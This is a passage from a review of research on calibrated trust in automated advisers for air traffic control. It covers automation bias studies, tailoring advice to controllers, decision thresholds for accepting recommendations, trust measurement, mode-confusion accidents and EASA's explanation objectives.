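Only the training about over-reliance clearly helped, cutting the average to 2.59, compared with 3.84 for students who had only learned that they could check. Students ordered to check averaged 3.31. Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member made a significant difference. None of the remedies reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

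A companion study by NASA found that the problem persisted in two-pilot crews, but it had no single pilots for comparison, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped. The student results may not apply to professional crews, because the second student was busy with multiplication problems and real crews have practised cross-checking each other for years.

This evidence moderately supports requiring training that explains over-reliance, and weighs against relying on a "Verify" label as a safeguard. Support for giving contrary evidence equal prominence is less direct, because students who saw the label still had to look elsewhere for that evidence. A better design might show "Fire warning: engine temperature normal" as a single message, so that the pilot cannot read the warning without the contrary evidence. That requirement is sensible, but neither the false fire trials nor Skitka's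 two experiments tested it.

### Controllers whose aid fails

Experienced controllers are also vulnerable to imperfect automation. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave them an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft in a simulation of Free Flight, a concept in which pilots and controllers share responsibility for decisions. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and their workload fell. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it.

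Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but that imperfect automation significantly worsened their performance.

These two studies are more relevant to control rooms than the studies with students, but both concern detection, so they provide less evidence about whether a controller would accept a recommendation to make a bad turn. They support showing controllers all the traffic rather than only the pairs the software has flagged.

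In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) concluded that an aid that proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft helped in both light and heavy traffic despite its mistakes, as long as its reliability stayed above a threshold. The risk of over-reliance is therefore a reason to design and test such aids carefully, but not necessarily to do without them.

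Evidence from cars is more recent but less consistent. Studies disagreed about whether partial automation changes drivers' workload or how much they look away from the road, so Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

A system that proposes a turn takes over more of the controller's thinking than one that only highlights a conflict. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues found that routine performance improved as the degree of automation rose, with an average rank correlation of 0.51. But the higher the degree of automation, the worse people performed when it broke down and they had to take over, with a correlation of −0.34.

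The trade-off was sharpest where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This is roughly the step from EASA's Level 1A to Level 1B, where recommendations begin. However, only two of the six experiments that covered this step measured performance after a breakdown, and both used students.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels of automation predict behaviour. They object that 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used only students. The other four show little sign of the trade-off. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scope simulator, more automation improved the operators' situation awareness and made no difference to their routine performance or workload.

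The objection is fair, but it does not show that professionals are immune. Of the four experiments without students, only Metzger and Parasuraman's measured how people coped after a breakdown. The meta-analysis also scores that experiment as zero on every measure, although the experiment's published summary reports both a benefit from reliable automation and a cost from imperfect automation. This may be partly because the meta-analysis ranks conditions by statistical significance, which discards much of the detail. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about this method.

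Studies of students provide moderate evidence for requiring operators to keep choosing actions themselves when they may have to take over suddenly, but there is very little evidence from professionals. This requirement would also reduce the benefits of automation in routine operation.

### Needless alerts and early mistakes

A nuisance alert is an alert that requires no action from the operator. The software may have flagged a conflict that doesn't exist, or a real one that the controller has already dealt with. Either way, the controller has to stop to check the alert.

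Some nuisance alerts are unavoidable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains that an alerting system's performance depends on its sensitivity, meaning how well it tells real conflicts from harmless situations, and on the threshold at which it sounds. Lowering the threshold catches more real conflicts but produces more false alerts. Because real conflicts are rare, false alerts can easily outnumber them. The figures below are for a hypothetical detector that examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, 20 of them in real conflict. Its sensitivity is about the same in both columns.

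| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflicts detected | 19 | 16 |
| Real conflicts missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alerts | 100 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 16% | 62% |

At the low threshold, the detector gives a false alert for only 1% of safe pairs, but the controller still receives five false alerts for every real one. The controller may reasonably come to expect the next alert to be false, and so dismiss one of the 19 real ones. At the high threshold, an alert is far more likely to be real, but the detector misses three more conflicts.

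This arithmetic is a good reason to limit nuisance alerts, but that limit should be paired with one on missed conflicts, since a detector that never sounded would produce no nuisance alerts. For example, the standard might be that at least half of all alerts need action and that the system misses no more than one conflict in 20. The detector in the table fails this standard at both settings, so its developers would have to improve its sensitivity rather than adjust the threshold.

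Rovira and Parasuraman found that controllers did worse with an aid prone to missing conflicts than with one prone to false alarms. The difference was marginal, but it is a reason not to suppress alerts too eagerly.

Early mistakes can also lead operators to misjudge a system's reliability. If 95% of recommendations are sound, the chance of at least one unsound recommendation in the first ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Two controllers using the same system can therefore form very different opinions of it. The 60% who see no mistake in those ten have reason to think it perfect, while those who see one may judge it 90% reliable at best.

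People also seem to forgive machines less readily than colleagues. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) reviews earlier research and reports that people tend to trust automation more than a human adviser at first, but that errors easily damage this trust. The students in Skitka's experiment fit this pattern, as they underestimated their aid by 12 percentage points. Rovira and Parasuraman's controllers also fit it, as they felt more confident of managing without automation when theirs was imperfect.

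A controller who stops using an automated adviser after an early mistake never sees the later sound advice that would restore confidence. One way to prevent this is to have controllers practise in a simulator, with a representative mix of sound and unsound recommendations, before the system enters service. The evidence for requiring this is only suggestive, because these studies measured opinions and confidence rather than how many sound recommendations people rejected after an early error.

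### Advice that matches the operator's own solution

Operators also reject sound advice because they would have done something else. Researchers use the term "conformance" for the match between a recommendation and the operator's own choice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested its effect on 16 professional controllers in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013). Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), gives the full account.

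The controllers first solved a series of conflicts by hand. About two weeks later, they returned to a simulator that recommended solutions to the same conflicts, presented as the output of automation. Half were actually replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but workable ones. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, and they reported afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

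The same researchers later repeated the test with two smaller groups.

| Participants | Accepted, like their own solution | Accepted, unlike their own solution |
|---|---|---|
| 16 experienced controllers | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| 9 trainees | 14 of 18 (77.8%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |
| 5 experienced controllers | 19 of 20, both kinds together | |

Every recommendation in the main experiment would have resolved the conflict, so the rejections count as under-reliance. The controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, probably more than they would in live operations, because the researchers had told them that the recommendations might not be the best available and encouraged them to find their own, and because rejecting one had few consequences in a simulation. The difference of 18 percentage points between the rejection rates for the two kinds of advice is more informative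 than either rate alone.

The controllers also answered faster when the advice matched their own solution, taking 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds when it didn't. Traffic complexity affected acceptance just as much. They accepted 74.6% of recommendations in complex traffic and 57.0% in simpler traffic, and Westin suspects that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully. This did no harm because all the advice was workable, but if some recommendations had been unsound, the same pressure would probably have led the controllers to accept more of those too.

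Controllers rejected about a quarter of the recommendations that were their own solutions (64 of 256, or 61 according to the project page, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*). One possible explanation is that they dislike advice from a machine. The follow-up tested this by giving five experienced controllers identical advice labelled as coming either from automation or from a human controller. They rated the "human" advice as slightly safer and closer to their own approach, but the label made no visible difference to what they accepted.

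These controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, which left almost no room for a difference. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one explained that there was "no reason to distrust" the suggestions. The trainees' results add little to the case for conformance, since their two rates differ by only two recommendations, and *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports that the effect was not significant.

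A more convincing explanation for the rejections is that controllers do not always solve the same conflict the same way. When Westin examined how they solved repeated conflicts, they were consistent in broad strategy, such as whether to send an aircraft in front of or behind another, but varied in details such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. A replay of a controller's 20-degree turn from last month may therefore not match what that controller wants today.

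### What happened when MAHALO built the real thing

The early experiments only simulated an adviser tailored to the individual controller. MAHALO, a European research project, tried to build one. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report tests with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and they could analyse data from 32 of them.

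Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers received three kinds of recommendation. "Personal" ones were based on the individual's habits, "group" ones were based on the habits of the controllers as a whole, and "optimal" ones were designed to give a safe, short path regardless of habits. The display had three levels of explanation: a line for the new heading, the same line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, or the line and diagram with a written reason.

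If conformance were a dependable route to acceptance, the personal recommendations should have come out on top throughout. They did not.

| Test | What controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimal |
| Italy, second conflict | No clear winner; it depended on the display |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimal, ahead of group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group, ahead of optimal |

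These results are better evidence of how hard conformance is to achieve than of its effects. The project had too little data to train a machine learning model for each controller, so the researchers based the personal recommendations on patterns in six solutions per conflict. Most controllers had varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. In the first Italian test, which used the simplest display, controllers rated the personal recommendations as less like their own solutions than the optimal recommendations were. Their responses therefore don't show how controllers would react to recommendations that did resemble their own choices.

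The Italian controllers' optimal recommendations came early and aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart, while the Swedish controllers' came later and aimed for more than 10. This may explain why the Italian controllers mostly left theirs unchanged and the Swedish controllers often adjusted theirs.

Separation distance was the most promising clue to what controllers want. In the second Italian test, with the fullest display, controllers who normally kept aircraft about as far apart as the system did typically left its distance unchanged. The others changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles. This finding needs some caution because the researchers compared the two groups on seven measures, in four tests and at three display levels, which makes 84 possible comparisons. Eleven were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

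More explanation did not raise acceptance overall, and if anything the results leaned towards lower acceptance. Westin and colleagues sensibly argue that this is not a failure, because an explanation should help a controller decide whether the advice suits the situation, and sometimes the controller should reject it.

### Should advice be tailored to each operator?

The argument for tailoring is that an adviser is useless if controllers ignore it. Familiar advice also takes less time to assess, which matters most in heavy traffic. Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest using tailored advice mainly to introduce a new system. The adviser would first imitate the controller, then offer better solutions as the controller came to trust it.

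Drawing on MAHALO and a related project, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) report in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* that the greatest benefits came from advice that closely matches the controller's own approach and comes with little explanation. They add that transparency is not necessarily required if the system is effective. But familiar advice with little explanation is likely to discourage checking. The MAHALO tests measured acceptance, agreement, workload and speed, and did not include deliberately unsound advice, so they cannot show whether controllers would have noticed when the system was wrong.

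Tailoring also weakens the adviser as an independent check. Suppose a controller working alone would choose an unsound solution in 20 of 1,000 conflicts. An independent adviser that is right 95% of the time would propose a sound solution in about 19 of those 20, giving the controller a chance to reconsider. An adviser that copied the controller perfectly would propose the same unsound solution in all 20, and its agreement would look like independent confirmation.

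Westin warns that conformance can increase trust and acceptance regardless of how well the system performs. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that conformance will sometimes just reproduce human errors, and that personal styles may complicate handovers, when one controller has to understand what another was doing and why. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend testing personalised systems against performance targets, and say the aim should not be solely to copy human decisions.

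Gradually withdrawing the imitation, as proposed for new systems, would also leave controllers working with an adviser that no longer behaved like the one they had learned to trust. They could infer little about its reliability from their earlier experience. A provider that tried this would at least have to tell controllers about each change and test them again afterwards.

The evidence justifies a narrower form of tailoring. Where several solutions are equally safe, there is little harm in proposing the one that a controller finds easiest to assess, and MAHALO gives tentative support for using separation distance in this way. A requirement could read:

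> The system may adjust recommendations to a controller's preferred separation distance, within limits that the service provider has assessed as safe. It shall not use the controller's past solutions to determine whether a recommendation is sound. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, controllers shall reject at least as many unsound recommendations with this adjustment as without it.

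## What should a requirement for well-placed trust say?

A requirement for well-placed trust should specify how often operators must accept sound advice and reject unsound advice, both where the system performs well and where it performs badly. It should not specify a level of trust, because controllers who accept everything, like Operator A, would most easily meet a requirement that they "shall have high trust in the heading adviser".

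### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The usual starting point for trust calibration is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust as trust that falls short of them. It gives examples of both. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. In a case of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

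Lee and See add two more properties because being right about a system on average is not enough. Resolution is how closely changes in trust follow changes in the system's capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, a controller might trust the heading adviser's turns but not its climbs. With high temporal specificity, the controller would trust it less as a storm moved in.

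Suppose the adviser issues 900 of its 1,000 recommendations in clear weather, where 10 are unsound, and 100 in thunderstorms, where 40 are unsound.

| | Clear weather | Thunderstorms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that are sound | 98.9% | 60% | 95% |
| Operator C, who ignores the weather, expects | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Operator D, who partly allows for it, expects | 97% | 77% | 95% |
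| Operator E, who knows the system well, expects | 99% | 60% | 95% |

All three would give the same correct answer if asked how reliable the system is. But C's trust does not change with the weather, and D's trust drops by 20 percentage points when the system's reliability drops by 39.

Some evidence suggests that people behave like D. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) analysed data from 80 online participants who judged whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, then saw an automated aid's answer and could switch to it. Over six blocks of trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. When participants disagreed with the aid, they became more willing to switch as it improved and less willing as it got worse, but only by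 about 2 or 3 percentage points per block, while the aid's reliability changed by 10 points. The squares were in a ratio of 51 to 49, so participants probably had little idea when the aid was wrong.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) explains that when a task gets harder, people may rely more on an automated aid because they doubt themselves, even though the aid is also making more mistakes. If those mistakes are obvious, people may instead trust the aid less.

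Drivers do better at adjusting their trust at the right time. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (*How Can I Trust You?*, 2025) put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car, where they could watch videos. When the car drifted slightly towards the lane markings in heavy rain, the drivers reported less trust, watched the road more and took over more often. In a later drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust dropped at once and then recovered fully, while monitoring rose when the swerving began and fell as soon as it ended.

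It is hard to say whether that full recovery was appropriate. Nobody had told the drivers the system's limits, so they could not know whether the fault had gone. An operator in the same position should probably keep checking until someone explains the failure.

### When to accept a recommendation

How much trust is enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is sound, *a* the cost of accepting an unsound one and *r* the cost of rejecting a sound one. Correct decisions cost nothing extra. On average, accepting then costs (1 − *p*)*a* and rejecting costs *pr*. Accepting is cheaper when

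(1 − *p*)*a* < *pr*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *r*).

If a wrong rejection does harm *r* and a wrong acceptance does 20*r*, the threshold for accepting a recommendation is a 20/21 probability that it is right, or about 0.952. A system that is right 95% of the time falls just short of that, so an operator who knows nothing else about a recommendation should not accept it unchecked. Accepting everything does an average of 0.05 × 20*r*, or 1.0*r*, of harm per recommendation, only slightly more than the 0.95*r* from rejecting everything. Operators can reduce harm much more by telling sound recommendations from unsound ones.

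| Policy | Unsound accepted | Sound rejected | Cost per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything (Operator A) | 50 | 0 | 1.0*r* |
| Reject everything | 0 | 950 | 0.95*r* |
| Check everything (Operator B) | 10 | 95 | 0.295*r*, plus checking |
| Accept in clear weather, reject in storms, check nothing | 10 | 60 | 0.26*r* |
| Check as B does in clear weather, reject in storms | 2 | 149 | 0.189*r*, plus checking |

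Knowing where a system fails can be as useful as checking every recommendation. Operator B does better by checking than by rejecting everything, as long as the loss from each check is less than 0.655*r*. But an operator who checks nothing and knows only that the adviser performs poorly in storms gets 0.26*r*, slightly more than B.

The last row assumes that B catches 80% of unsound advice and rejects 10% of sound advice in any weather. In storms, B would accept 54 sound recommendations and 8 unsound ones. Only 87% of the accepted recommendations would be sound, which is well below the threshold. B would therefore do better to ignore the adviser until the storm passes, and it would be better still if the provider switched it off.

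Under this rule, a requirement should test whether operators place the adviser's reliability in each condition on the correct side of the 95.2% threshold. It need not ask them for accurate percentages. Operator D overestimates reliability in storms by 17 percentage points but would make the same decisions as Operator E, because both put reliability below the threshold in storms and above it in clear weather. Operator C expects 95% everywhere, and so would be as suspicious of the excellent clear-weather advice as of the rest.

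The threshold depends on how bad a wrong acceptance is compared with a wrong rejection. For a last-chance recommendation, where the two may be equally bad, it falls to 0.5. Accepting everything then gives an expected loss of 0.05*r* per recommendation, less than half the 0.105*r* from B's decisions. If a wrong acceptance is 100 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold rises to 0.990, and even the clear-weather advice falls just short of it. B's decisions would then give an expected loss of 1.095*r*, more than rejecting everything, so controllers who check no better than B would be safer without the adviser.

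These figures assume that an operator who rejects a recommendation has the time and skill to find a sound alternative. During design, they help a provider decide when the system should offer advice and what training should cover, but controllers will not calculate them on shift.

### Why "increase trust" is the wrong goal

Suppose a publicity campaign persuades Operator B to trust the adviser more. B now accepts 905 sound recommendations instead of 855, but also 20 unsound ones instead of 10. The 50 extra correct acceptances avoid a loss of 50*r*, while the 10 extra wrong ones add a loss of 200*r*. At these stakes, raising trust reduces the total loss only if it adds more than 20 correct acceptances for every wrong one. Yet the control room's acceptance rate would have risen from 86.5% to 92.5%, which a project manager might well report as a success.

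*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for calibrating trust rather than only trying to increase it. Lowering trust indiscriminately would be just as crude, and trusting people may not be the problem. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say the idea needs more research.

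### Questionnaires, agreement and separate rates

People's answers about how much they trust automation are a poor guide to what they do, although asking is the simplest way to measure trust. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 US Army aviators four simulated flying tasks to manage at once, with automation available for each. The aviators could switch it on themselves or wait for a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. Neither a questionnaire on their general attitude to technology nor one on their trust, given after each trial, predicted how much they used the automation. Workload did predict whether they followed the prompts, with busier aviators following them more often.

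The aviators also used automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. This may reflect very poor resolution, but the five-minute trials gave them little time to notice the difference, and a study of 17 people can easily miss a real effect. Other research also suggests that stated trust is only weakly linked to behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. Holland and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour as the aid's reliability changed, while their stated trust stayed flat.

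Questionnaires can also miss differences between systems. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision Making* (2020) reports average trust scores of 4.02 for a baseline version of a weather tool, 4.57 with moderate support and 4.58 with high support. A requirement for a score of at least 4.5 would not have distinguished the last two. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that calibration is a relation. A single overall rating cannot show it, because trust has to be compared with how the system performed.

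Agreement rates, the share of recommendations that operators accept, measure behaviour, but they cannot measure calibration either. Operators B and F both accept 865 recommendations, but F barely looks at the traffic and chooses which to accept more or less at random.

| | Operator B | Operator F |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Sound recommendations accepted | 855 of 950 (90%) | 822 of 950 (86.5%) |
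| Unsound recommendations rejected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Cost per recommendation, if *a* = 20*r* | 0.295*r* | 0.988*r* |

F's decisions are no better than accepting everything or rejecting everything, and the agreement rate does not show this. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formally separates the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell one case from another. B and F follow the advice equally often, so the whole difference in loss between them comes from how well they tell cases apart.

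*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Even among these, 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. Sixteen reported overall decision accuracy, a measure that would rank Operator A above Operator B. Twenty used novices, so the experiments' methods are more useful to transport than their results.

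Separate rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection also have a weakness, because an operator may reject an unsound turn after a careful check or just because they already had a different turn in mind. Many recent studies therefore have people decide before they see the advice, then let them revise. The researchers count how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice ("relative AI reliance") and how often people who were right resist wrong advice ("relative self-reliance").

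This two-step method suits a laboratory better than a control room. Controllers who have to solve every conflict before seeing the recommendation gain little from the adviser, and will probably check the recommendations more carefully than on an ordinary shift. Collecting controllers' own solutions beforehand, as Westin did, avoids this but is less reliable, because those solutions vary. The two separate rates are better for a pass-or-fail requirement. The two-step measures and questionnaires can then help explain a failure. Questionnaires, for example, may show that controllers dislike or misunderstand the system.

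### How controllers treat imperfect tools

Working controllers seem to have better calibrated trust than most of these experiments suggest. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held discussions of about an hour with 12 controllers. One controller recalled that at least half of the potential conflicts between aircraft flagged by prediction software "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another called 90% of what a tool did "spot on" but had learned where to be careful after being "caught out here before".

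Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge as "trust contours", a mental map of where a tool deserves more or less trust. In Lee and See's terms, it is trust with high specificity. Controllers learn these contours partly from their own experience and partly from colleagues. They work in fixed groups called watches, whose members swap tips about the tools, and each watch uses the same tool differently.

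A follow-up, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), describes how controllers avoid being misled. They recognise unusual cases in which a tool needs checking, know something about how it works, and compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to base a decision solely on a tool.

British rail signallers at four control centres agreed that automatic route setting performed well when trains were running normally, but most thought it handled disruption badly. They seldom switched it off, and instead stepped in where they expected it to choose badly. Those who stepped in least tended to report understanding it better, although only 21 signallers took part.

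Fieldwork of this kind is good evidence that professionals can learn how an imperfect tool behaves, but much weaker evidence about how well they decide. Procter and Rouncefield did not count how many real conflicts controllers dismissed or how many false ones they acted on, and "90%" is one person's impression. The tools they discuss mostly give warnings, whereas a recommendation offers a ready-made answer. They mention, as a likely future use, an agent whose recommendations the controller can accept or reject, but the controllers they observed were not working with one.

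The experiments in which professionals did badly, such as the false engine fire, mostly involved a failure the participants had no reason to expect. Controllers on a watch have had years to learn the failures that recur. Both findings can be true, because experience teaches people a tool's regular weaknesses but does little to prepare them for a rare one.

Very reliable systems make unsound recommendations far too rarely for operators to learn any pattern from them. A controller who receives 20 recommendations a shift will see about one unsound recommendation per shift if the system is 95% reliable, but only about one every 50 shifts if it is 99.9% reliable. Simulator training would have to supply the missing examples.

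### Is calibration the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply trust calibration far beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker's trust was well calibrated, since the path really was shorter. The better question was whether to take the shortest path at all, or to wait or turn back.

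They argue that calibration works for "small-world" problems, where the options, the goals and the correct answer are all clear. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown or still changing, so there is nothing fixed to calibrate trust against. They make the same objection to Guo and colleagues' method, which assumes that we know how bad each outcome would be.

A conflict between two aircraft is close to a small-world problem. Controllers have a defined minimum separation, a limited set of manoeuvres and usually a clear idea of what counts as safe. The relative harm of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections is uncertain, but the decision may not be very sensitive to it. If a wrong acceptance is 10 to 50 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold lies between 90.9% and 98.0%. The adviser's 98.9% in clear weather is above that range, and its 60% in storms is below it.

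Their objection applies more strongly to the diversion assistant. Its suggested airport may have a long enough runway and good connections, yet be a poor choice for a passenger who needs a hospital. The crew may also do better to hold until the weather clears. Two experienced captains could reasonably disagree, and then nobody can say whether a crew that accepted the suggestion over-relied on it. For such systems, evaluators should score only the cases on which a panel of experts agrees, and should separately examine whether the crew considered the main alternatives. Benk and Sokol concede that judging how a decision was made is difficult, because people find it hard to call a decision good when it ended badly.

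### Three model requirements

The requirements below are for the heading adviser. They place the duties on the provider, in keeping with Procter and Rouncefield's view that interfaces should support calibration in real time rather than leave controllers to do all the adapting. The figures are illustrative, and the 95.2% assumes the 20-to-1 cost ratio used above.

The first requirement deals with conditions in which the advice is too poor to use:

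> The service provider shall measure the share of recommendations that are sound, separately for each type of manoeuvre and each weather condition in the safety assessment. Where the share is below 95.2%, the system shall withhold its recommendations and show that it is doing so, unless a human-in-the-loop simulation demonstrates that at least 95.2% of the recommendations controllers accept in that condition are sound.

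In the thunderstorm example, controllers who accept 54 of the 60 sound recommendations would have to reject at least 38 of the 40 unsound ones to keep the adviser switched on, but Operator B rejects 32.

The second tests whether controllers know the system's strengths and weaknesses before they depend on it:

> Before operational use, training shall enable controllers to identify the conditions in which the system's advice is and is not reliable enough to accept after a routine check. In a test of 20 traffic scenarios covering every listed condition, each controller shall classify at least 18 correctly, judged against the system's measured reliability.

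Operators D and E could pass this test, but C could not, because C expects the same reliability everywhere. A display of the system's confidence might help controllers on shift, but the test should measure what they know without it.

The third is about timing, and it applies in both directions because caution that outlasts a problem leads to under-reliance:

> In a human-in-the-loop simulation, the system's reliability shall fall during a session and later recover. Controllers shall have the same indications as they would in service. In the ten minutes after the fall, they shall reject at least 90% of unsound recommendations. In the ten minutes after the recovery, they shall accept at least 90% of sound ones. A panel of experienced controllers shall agree beforehand which recommendations are sound.

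Ten minutes of traffic contains only a few recommendations, so the evaluators would have to pool results from many sessions to show that controllers meet either figure. They should pool the periods after the fall separately from those after the recovery, because a controller who accepted everything would fail completely after the fall and do perfectly after the recovery.

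## What must operators be told about what the system is doing and why?

To decide whether to accept a recommendation, an operator needs to know the system's current mode and task, what data it is using, why it made the recommendation, and what it will do next. Each piece of information helps prevent a different mistake, as the heading adviser shows.

| Information | Example | Mistake it can prevent |
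|---|---|---|
| Mode and task | The adviser proposes turns but does not send them | The controller waits for a turn that nobody has sent |
| Data | The radar track for aircraft B is 20 seconds old | The controller accepts a turn based on an outdated position |
| Reasons | The turn keeps aircraft A clear of aircraft B | The controller accepts a turn that ignores aircraft C |
| Next action | The adviser will propose a turn back in four minutes | The controller gives A another instruction that clashes with it |

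Most of the research concerns the reasons for a system's output. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes transparency, which shows what a system is doing and how it works, from explainability, which shows why it produced a particular result. A conflict detector could display its entire neural network without helping the controller understand an alert. Reporting that two flight paths converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes would explain the alert, even though it reveals nothing about how the detector works. Operators mostly need this second kind of information. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), a literature review for the German Aerospace Center, likewise found that developers need to know how a model works inside, while end users need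 to know about its results and behaviour.

### Mode confusion in the cockpit

An autopilot has many modes, and the same setting can mean different things in each. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot believes the autopilot is in one mode but it is in another.

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its autopilot could follow either a descent angle or a vertical speed, and the same window showed either target. In angle mode, "-3.3" meant a descent at 3.3 degrees, which is 800 to 900 feet a minute at a typical approach speed. In vertical speed mode, "-33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, which is roughly how fast the aircraft descended. French investigators could not be certain what had happened, but they thought confusion between the two modes was a likely cause. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speeds in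 full.

Showing operators the name of a mode does not always tell them what the system is doing. In 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would maintain the aircraft's speed, but it had gone into a mode called "HOLD", in which it leaves the thrust levers where they are. The speed fell far below the target. The display showed the word "HOLD" the whole time, without indicating that nothing was controlling the speed.

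These crews had chosen their own settings and were not responding to recommendations, but a recommendation system with more than one mode can mislead operators in the same way. The remote tower assistant described earlier sometimes only advises and sometimes acts unless the controller vetoes the action. A controller who thinks it is only advising may still be reading the proposal when the system carries it out. The display should show what will happen if the controller does nothing, for example "No action unless you approve" or "Sends in 20 seconds unless you veto".

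Operators also need to know why a display is empty. There may be no conflicts, or the provider may have switched the adviser off because of thunderstorms. For abnormal situations, EASA wants a system to determine whether it has stopped functioning, is functioning but giving inappropriate output, or could function but is receiving unreliable information. A controller would respond differently to each, so a single "system fault" light would be of little use.

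Shipping has a similar problem at handovers. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) found that when people on shore operate autonomous ships, unsafe human actions concentrate in handovers and emergencies. This is also when operators are most likely to be wrong about who or what is steering.

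### EASA's objectives on explanation

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper has eight objectives for the explanations operators receive. They apply from Level 1B upward, where systems begin to support decisions. EASA considers the existing rules for interface design sufficient for Level 1A.

| Objective | What the developer should do | Heading adviser |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out what explanation each output needs | A proposed turn needs a reason; an altitude readout does not |
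| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | "Passes 6 miles behind B", not "conflict resolved" |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge whether the action is appropriate | Show how far apart the aircraft will pass |
| EXP-13 | Choose a level of detail that suits the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust | One line in busy traffic, more in quiet traffic |
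| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail, if the system allows customisation | A setting for short or full explanations |
| EXP-15 | Decide when the explanation becomes available | Before the controller radios the turn |
| EXP-16 | Provide an explanation, or more detail, on request | A "Why?" button |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | B really is the reason for the turn |

EXP-12 is the most important of these for accepting and rejecting recommendations, because it ties the explanation to a judgement the operator must make. EASA suggests six things an explanation might contain: the goal, the assumptions and context behind the system's training, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-offs it made, and the sources of its data. A controller with a minute to decide could not read all six. In EXP-13, EASA warns that a detailed explanation takes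 mental effort to process, while a terse one may leave the user without enough understanding.

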